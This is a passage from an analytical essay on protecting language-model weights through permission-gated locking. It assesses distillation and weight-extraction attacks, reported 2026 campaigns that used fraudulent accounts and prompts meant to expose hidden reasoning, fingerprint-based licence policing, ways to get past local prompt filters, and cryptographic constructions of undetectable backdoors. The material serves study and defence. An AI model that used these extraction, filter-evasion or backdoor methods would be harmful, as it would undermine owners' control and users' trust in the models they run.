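The theorem gives a number of answers that is enough to copy a model. An owner who releases more than that is exposed, at least to an attacker who can find the best-fitting function. An owner who releases fewer may still be exposed, because the theorem does not show that copying requires that many answers.

Learning theory also has results on how many answers are necessary to copy a model, and the appendix of *OML* cites one for yes-or-no classifiers. These results apply to the hardest case in a class of models and assume the learner knows nothing else about the model. But someone copying a language model can start from a free one that already handles grammar, common facts and simple programming, and can choose the most informative prompts instead of drawing them at random.

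The formula gives a limit too high to help much. The number of weights is a convenient rough value for a neural network's pseudo-dimension, so d is roughly 8 billion for a model with 8 billion weights. With ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the limit is 8 × 10⁹ / 0.01, or about 8 × 10¹¹ answers. The log(1/δ) term is negligible. A customer who requested one answer every second would take about 25,000 years to reach this limit.

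The result also depends heavily on how the owner measures error. For a model with several outputs, Cheng and colleagues average the squared differences over all of them. A language model's output in one pass is a list of about 130,000 probabilities that add up to one. The squared differences between two such lists add up to at most 2, so their average is at most about 0.000015. Any model, even one that produces gibberish, therefore meets the target of ε = 0.1 without any queries. A stricter target of ε = 0.000001 gives a cap of 8 × 10²¹ answers, ten billion times the first figure.

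The attacker can also reduce d by adjusting only 20 million numbers while fine-tuning a free model. This searches a much smaller class of models, for which the formula gives 2 billion answers at ε = 0.1. The theorem then applies only if that class contains the owner's model, which it probably does not, but the attacker may be satisfied with a close copy.

### What counts as a copy

The most ambitious aim is to recover the weights themselves. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues did this for simple models that companies such as Amazon and BigML offered as hosted services. A logistic regression adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then converts the total into a probability. Reversing the conversion turns each answer into a linear equation in the weights and the constant, so 101 suitable queries are enough to recover a model with 100 weights. The attacks still worked when the model returned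 only the predicted category, but they needed many more queries.

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of several commercial language models. This layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are two internal numbers, a and b, and the scores for three tokens are a, b and a + b. An attacker who sees the score lists (1, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 5) can notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two. With enough score lists, an attacker can use the same kind of algebra to work out how many internal numbers there are and recover the last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

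Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to hinder the attack. In an 8-billion-parameter model whose last layer converts 4,096 internal values into scores for a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, that layer contains about 530 million weights, less than 7 per cent of the total. Nobody has published a way to recover the rest of a large language model from its answers.

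A competitor can copy a model without its weights through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original 2015 method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this is impossible through a commercial API that doesn't reveal those probabilities, so copiers train on the teacher's text instead. The student has different weights and makes different mistakes from the teacher, but it may be about as capable.

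Copying one skill takes far fewer answers. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and several smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5 per cent of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1 and 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o. In the same month, a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The resulting model, called s1, solved 50 per cent of the competition's problems, up from about 27 per cent before the training.

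DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are a millionth of the 8 × 10¹¹ from Theorem 3. Neither student was a full copy of its teacher, and both started as capable models, so the examples may have brought out abilities they already partly had. But a partial copy would be enough for someone who wants a cheap mathematics tutor. Such a copy would probably lose *OML*'s extraction game, which tests it on prompts of all kinds, and so would a copy that could only find software vulnerabilities. An attacker who also has badly masked weights, as in the Collapse attack, needs even fewer examples.

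### Reports of large-scale distillation

In February 2026 several American laboratories accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and Google described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models, according to Fox News. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed account, reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together made more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

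Anthropic's later counts were larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba for May to July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's counts with the bound from Theorem 3, and its two Alibaba rows cover overlapping periods.

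| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | How many times fewer than 8 × 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 5.3 million |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 235,000 |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 62,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 28,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 5,300 |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 35,000 |
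| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 66,000 |
| Zhipu | June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 235,000 |

The comparison changes greatly if each token of an answer counts separately, as it would if the owner had to permit every pass through the model. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns reported in February, which is between a fifth and a half of the bound of 8 × 10¹¹. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, well above the bound. The tokens of one answer depend on each other, so they are not the independent examples that the theorem requires. Still, an owner who adopted the cap would first have to decide whether it counts answers or tokens, and that choice changes the total by a factor of more than 10,000.

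Some laboratories also used their own customers' requests as realistic prompts. According to Infobae, Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's replies. Forwarded requests come close to the random sample of ordinary use that Theorem 3 assumes, and they look like ordinary use because real people wrote them.

All the counts in the table come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. In a joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the Chinese state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a former head of a SenseTime research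 institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. SenseTime was among the seven laboratories that Anthropic accused in September.

The copiers' gains are harder to establish than the amount of data they collected. Anthropic attributes the rapid progress of these laboratories in significant part to American models. Interconnects, whose author helped to build the open model Olmo 3, is more sceptical. It considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible but the other two campaigns large enough to improve a model noticeably, since one stage of Olmo 3's training used only 20 billion tokens of comparable data. However, training on another model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising on tasks. The model being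 trained has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power. This assessment predates Alibaba's campaign, which had about nine times as many exchanges as the three February campaigns together.

### Query budgets and identity checks

The simplest defence is to limit how many answers each customer can get. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba came from more than 25,000 accounts over 45 days, or about 26 per account per day. Many office workers send that many prompts, so a cap low enough to stop the campaign would have stopped them too. At the later peak, some 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. A daily cap could stop that, but it would also interrupt programmers whose tools send hundreds of requests in a working day, and the copier could open more accounts.

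Users can't evade a cap on the total number of answers by opening multiple accounts. But to keep anyone from collecting 800,000 answers, the owner would have to stop selling to everyone after 800,000, a total that a successful model can reach within hours.

Query budgets therefore depend on knowing who the customers are. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes that copiers abused most. It also looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other signs that accounts are linked. Resellers make customers harder to identify. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

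These checks reduce honest users' privacy and cause delays, and some people cannot prove their identity in the required form. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access. The owner of a locked model that runs on users' machines faces the same trade-off, and may have less information. If users submit only a fingerprint of each prompt, the owner can count requests but cannot tell that thousands are variations on one question.

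### Coarser outputs

Another defence is to make each answer less informative. An owner can release only the finished text and withhold the scores for possible tokens. The attack on the last layer showed that this is sensible. The lock must then cover the whole generation loop. Otherwise, users receive the scores after every pass, which give them the probabilities that the original form of distillation needs. However, withholding the scores makes it harder for honest developers to measure how confident the model is.

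Reasoning models write out the steps that lead to their answers, and this record is more valuable than scores. Most hosted services hide it or show only a summary. Interconnects suggests that Google hid Gemini's record, which researchers had already used in early work, because it feared distillation. Hiding the record deprives users of a way to check how the model reached its answer. Copiers look for ways around the restriction. Infobae reports that Alibaba's operators added to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

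Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes how they work. Anthropic restricts how reasoning records can move between accounts and models, so that a copier can't use an older, less protected model to reveal a newer one's reasoning. Two classifiers look for attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic also bans linked accounts faster, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign begins.

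According to KultureGeek, some customers had to adapt their software to the measures, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its filters block. This makes repeated attempts expensive for copiers, but honest customers also pay when the filters block them by mistake. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent, so the filters could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

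These results are Anthropic's own and nobody has audited them. They count reasoning tokens taken from Anthropic's platform, so a copier who moved to another provider would appear as a success. Even a large reduction may leave enough exchanges to train a copy. A 90 per cent cut, applied evenly to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, would leave 15 million, about the total for the February campaigns. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its smaller models.

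### Raising the price of copying

An owner can reply that a lock only has to make copying cost more than a licence. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Interconnects estimates would cost $1.5 to $4 million. Fraudulent accounts, bans, charges for blocked requests and training the student model add to this. A company that cares only about money will buy a licence if that costs less than copying. Delay also helps the owner, since a copy that arrives six months late competes with the owner's next model. Cheng and colleagues accept that absolute guarantees are unattainable and that owners must rely partly on economics. But the secret question-and-answer pairs in OML 1.0 probably wouldn't expose a distilled copy, because the copy's training data would not normally include them.

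A commercial owner can tolerate some copying as long as most customers keep paying, but an owner who locks a model because it could help someone carry out a cyberattack can't. A state-backed laboratory may be willing to pay far more for a copy than the copy would earn. The copier needs to reproduce only the dangerous skill, and Anthropic expects the copy to lack the original's safeguards. If the copier then publishes the weights, everyone else gets the skill for free, however much the first copy cost.

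Zhipu's case shows that stronger defences can protect a developer's best model but still leave its older models open to distillation. According to Infobae, the company first tried to extract cyber capabilities from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, found its defences too hard to overcome and switched to the older Opus 4.6. The Tribune relays Anthropic's claim that Zhipu developed its GLM-5.3 model with cyber capabilities taken from leading American models. A US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, able to build complete exploits.

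## What permissions can enforce, and what users and auditors give up

Even if nobody copies the model or breaks its lock, the owner can enforce only conditions they can check before issuing a permission. Those conditions depend mostly on whether the owner sees the prompt.

### What the owner can check

In *OML*'s main design, the customer sends the owner only a fingerprint of each prompt, so the owner cannot tell a request for a poem from a request for a working exploit. The owner does know which account is asking and how often, and can charge for each answer, cap the number of answers, and stop serving a customer whose licence has expired. Tokens the customer already has keep working after that, because software on the customer's machine has no reliable clock, but each token works for only one prompt.

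A plain fingerprint can still reveal a predictable prompt. The owner can compute the fingerprints of a thousand likely medical questions and look for matches. Cheng and colleagues mention that a cryptographic commitment could serve as the fingerprint. A commitment mixes in a random number that only the user knows, so the owner can't test guesses. This also prevents the owner from blocking a list of known harmful prompts, though a user could evade such a list by adding a comma to a prompt.

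Cheng and colleagues want the model to be "loyal", meaning that it enforces the owner's safety and ethical rules before it produces an answer. They also want hospitals and banks to keep their data private. A fingerprint alone doesn't allow both, because an owner who can't read prompts can enforce rules about who uses the model but not about what they use it for. Such rules could reserve a model for certified security professionals, as Reuel and colleagues suggest, but they wouldn't stop a certified professional from misusing it.

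An owner who sees the prompt can refuse it, as a hosted service does. But showing the owner the prompt takes away the user's privacy, which was a main reason for running the model locally.

### Proving that a prompt passed a filter

Zero-knowledge proofs can hide part of a model's input, as *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) notes, and this allows a middle course:

1. The owner publishes a filter, a classifier that either allows or refuses a prompt. Keeping it small limits the cost of the proof.
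2. The user runs the filter on the prompt and computes the prompt's fingerprint.
3. The user proves that the prompt behind this fingerprint is one the filter allows, without revealing the prompt.
4. The owner checks the proof and signs the fingerprint.

Network security has a precedent for screening data that stays encrypted. *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) describes BlindBox, a proposal that lets network equipment check encrypted traffic against the kind of rules that virus scanners use. If the equipment finds a suspicious string, it can decrypt the whole packet. The sender must send everything twice, once in ordinary encrypted form and once in a form suited to the search.

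Searching for known strings works much better for viruses than for harmful requests, which people can phrase in too many ways to list. A user who runs the filter on their own computer can also keep rewriting a request until it passes, and the model's owner never learns about the failed attempts. The operator of a hosted service sees these attempts and can close the account.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) constructs language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Roughly, a powerful model may be able to decode a disguised request that a weaker filter cannot. The result means that nobody can prove a filter safe for every model, though it doesn't show that filters fail on ordinary models, because the ones in the paper are specially built. The paper also finds natural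 settings in which filtering the answers is intractable.

### A file that nobody can recall

As long as no one has broken the lock, the owner can withdraw a flawed model by refusing to issue new tokens, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

Once the lock breaks, the owner can do very little. A hosted service can replace weak software on its own servers, but a user who has downloaded a badly locked file can keep attacking it even after the owner releases a version with a better lock. One successful attacker can publish the readable weights, so the lock has to withstand every attack that anyone discovers for as long as the model is worth stealing. Theft of the owner's signing key would be just as serious, because every distributed copy has the matching public key built in and would accept the thief's tokens.

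If the owner goes bankrupt or loses the signing key, users can run the model only on prompts for which they already have tokens. The owner could leave a copy of the key with a trustee, but the trustee could then authorise any use. Splitting the key among several trustees would reduce that risk.

### Enforcement after the fact

OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues tested, leaves the weights readable and is designed to catch hosts, the companies that offer the model to the public, if they break the licence. A host signs a licence, puts down a deposit, and requests a permission from a central platform for every query it serves.

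Before releasing the model, the owner trains it to give particular responses to secret questions. These question-and-response pairs are the model's fingerprints (unrelated to the fingerprints of prompts). Inspectors pose as ordinary customers and ask the host a secret question. If the host's answer matches and the platform has no record of a permission, the host has used the model without reporting it and loses money from its deposit.

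If a host skips the permission for a share α of its queries, and inspectors make n independent checks, the chance that it escapes detection is

(1 − α)ⁿ.

A host that hides 5 per cent of its queries has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving 100 checks, or about 0.6 per cent. One that hides only 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance. (The paper's appendix redefines α as the share with permission and then prints the chance of being caught as the chance of escape.)

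The host learns each secret question when an inspector uses it, so each works only once. The owner therefore needs many, but embedding too many harms the model's other abilities. In tests on Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues embedded 1,024 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy. At three checks a day, these would last 341 days.

They also measured how many fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 instructions:

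| Fingerprints embedded | Still working after fine-tuning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 256 | 254 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 712 | 70% |
| 2,048 | 962 | 47% |
| 4,096 | 1,049 | 26% |
| 8,192 | 1,171 | 14% |

If only 70 per cent of the fingerprints worked, a host that hides 5 per cent of its queries would escape detection in 100 checks about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent if they all worked.

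A host can also disrupt fingerprints unintentionally by adding its own instructions to each customer's text. This left 47.1 per cent of fingerprints working in the version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions. Training the fingerprints together with sample instructions raised that share to 98.1 per cent without reducing accuracy. In the basic version, the same training raised the share from 61.9 to 98.7 per cent but reduced accuracy on multiple-choice tasks from 55 to 46 per cent.

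Several hosts could also compare the answers of their differently marked copies. Cheng and colleagues prove that inspectors can still identify the copies involved if the owner places each fingerprint in a carefully chosen set of copies. The number of fingerprints needed grows in proportion to K² log N + K⁴ log K, where K is the number of cooperating copies and N is the number in circulation. With a thousand copies in circulation and the unknown constants left out, the formula gives about 150 fingerprints for three cooperating copies and 24,000 for ten, which is far more than Mistral-7B held without damage.

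These experiments mostly concern hosts that alter the model for ordinary reasons. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) criticizes earlier work for typically testing fingerprints only against such changes and not systematically studying malicious hosts. Newer designs are meant to be sturdier. *iSeal* (2025) ties the fingerprint to a secret key, and its tests included fine-tuning and attempts to guess the key. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads the owner's identity over many answers so that an inspector can reconstruct it even when some fail. It reports a loss of at most 0.02 in average benchmark accuracy.

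All these methods require the inspector to query the suspect model. Someone who runs the model at home, or a company that uses it only internally, offers no public service to query. The deposit also binds only hosts who signed the licence. Cheng and colleagues accept that penalties after the fact can protect an owner's income, whereas preventing harmful outputs requires control beforehand.

Users may also lose privacy under OML 1.0. As the appendix describes it, the host sends each customer's query to the platform to get a permission, so the platform can read the query.

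### What sealing a model takes away

Users of OML 1.0 can still study and adapt the model, but they could do little of either with a sealed model, whose weights stay hidden. Cursor could turn Kimi K2.5 into its own programming model because it had the weights. A hospital with an obfuscated model could not train it further on local records, because the file contains no readable weights.

Cheng and colleagues list encrypted models as modifiable. This is true in a narrow sense, because FHE lets users add encrypted changes to encrypted weights. Trask trained a small network that way. But the user could not tell whether the training had helped until the owner decrypted some answers. If the owner also requires proof that each answer came from the published weights, every answer from the modified model would fail.

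Sealing also limits what independent researchers can study. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Researchers who can read a model's weights can trace how it arrives at an answer and test how easily further training removes its safeguards. If the weights are sealed, they can only ask the model questions, and the owner can refuse them permission.

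Some auditing would still be possible, because an owner can prove a model's test score without revealing the weights, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes. An audit of a sealed file remains valid for every identical copy, whereas the operator of a hosted service can change the model after an audit. But a correct score doesn't show how the model behaves in cases the test didn't cover.

### Backdoors that tests cannot find

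An owner could deliberately hide such behaviour. A backdoor is a mechanism in a model that lets anyone with a secret key change its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but Snoogle can still sell applicants a service that guarantees approval by changing a few insignificant details in their forms.

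The first construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The altered model treats some insignificant details of the application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output Snoogle wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Applicants who have seen doctored forms can't produce new ones either.

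The first construction is essentially the permission gate, except that a valid signature unlocks a dishonest answer. Someone who can read the file could find the check, so it is guaranteed to stay hidden only from inspectors who are limited to asking the model questions. A second construction stays hidden even from inspectors who see all the weights and training data, but only in simple networks built on random features. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, and detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

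Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended this to any training method followed by iO. A simplified version of the argument uses the generator G from the puncturing proof:

1. Start with the obfuscated file of an honest model.
2. Before obfuscating, add a branch that changes the output if the input contains a string b with G(b) = y, where y is a random string as long as G's outputs. Almost certainly no such b exists, so the branch never runs. The function is unchanged, and iO hides the addition if the obfuscator pads both programs to the same size.
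3. Replace y with G(b) for a secret b. Outputs of G look random, so nobody notices, but the owner now has a string that triggers the branch.

An inspector who holds the entire file therefore can't tell the honest model from the backdoored one. Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that digital signatures exist, which keep people who see triggered inputs from making more. Their language-model version also needs a steganographic function, which hides the signal in ordinary-looking text. They call the constructions "purely theoretical".

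A permission-gated model would make triggering even easier, because the owner supplies a token with every prompt. If the signature scheme allows many valid signatures for one message, the owner could use a particular one as the trigger without changing the prompt. Users could prevent this by insisting on a scheme with only one valid signature per message, but the prompt itself could still contain a trigger.

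*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that doesn't require obfuscation. It makes a network produce nearly the same output for two very different inputs. In a miniature version, the trainer first picks the secret changes (+1, −1, +1, −1), then picks first-layer weights (3, 5, 4, 2) that cancel them, since 3 − 5 + 4 − 2 = 0. Adding the changes to the input (10, 10, 10, 10) gives (11, 9, 11, 9), and the weighted sum is 140 for both. Under standard assumptions, someone who has only the finished weights of a large layer cannot feasibly find changes that work equally well.

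The tampered weights also have almost the same distribution as honest random ones. For a first layer that compresses n numbers into m, the statistical distance between the two is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a distance of about 0.1. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could then tell a tampered network from an honest one at most 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

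| Source | Networks covered | What the inspector has |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Answers only |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Simple networks with random features | The whole file |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network after iO | The whole file |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and restricted later layers | The whole file and unlimited computing power |

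The last construction requires a fixed random first layer, which ordinary language models do not have. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that honest owners can use their knowledge of the secret changes to prove that they trained the model. A verifier needs only two queries to check this.

Some backdoors are much easier to uncover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule enters the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor. The result also does not cover backdoors that enter through the weights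 or the random numbers, both of which the owner of a sealed model controls.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three remedies, none of which fully solves the problem for a sealed model:

- The buyer can train the model a little further. Their signature backdoors can survive this, and a sealed model generally rules it out.
- The buyer can add random noise to each input. This works only if they know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and it suits images and measurements better than words.
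- The trainer can prove that they followed an agreed procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers, and it is less help when the buyer relies on the trainer to decide what the procedure should be.

Users of a sealed model therefore have to trust its owner. Readable weights let many independent people look for problems and try to remove them, although two of the constructions show that readable weights don't guarantee safety.

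### Openness and control

Whether this loss is acceptable depends partly on how dangerous open release is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues for control on the grounds that open weights have "no undo button". Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken the safeguards by fine-tuning. Licences are also hard to enforce, and Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

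Özcan and colleagues reject a general ban and propose a tiered system in which developers release more openly as they demonstrate more safety. They concede that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but think it is a mistake to wait for clear evidence of harm when a release cannot be undone.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions can move risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a count that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with GPUs available in only 30 of them. For many other countries, adapting a downloaded model is one of the few ways to have AI they control. Without that option, people turn to foreign services or unsupervised tools. Gomes also notes that hosted models can be tampered with. Researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to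 undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

Gomes proposes keeping weights widely available and building the safeguards into chips, overseen by an international body comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This plan needs chips that resist tampering by their owners, but current server chips do not resist physical attacks. Replacing the older chips already in use would also take years.

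A sealed model would only partly meet each side's demands. A ministry in a country without GPU clouds could keep its prompts within the country if it had suitable hardware and the model's owner accepted fingerprints. But the ministry could not adapt the model to local languages, and a foreign company could cut off its access by refusing to issue tokens. For Özcan and colleagues, the lock would supply something like the missing undo button, but it would make the safety on which their tiers depend harder for outsiders to test. It would also restrain only developers who chose to use it. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.
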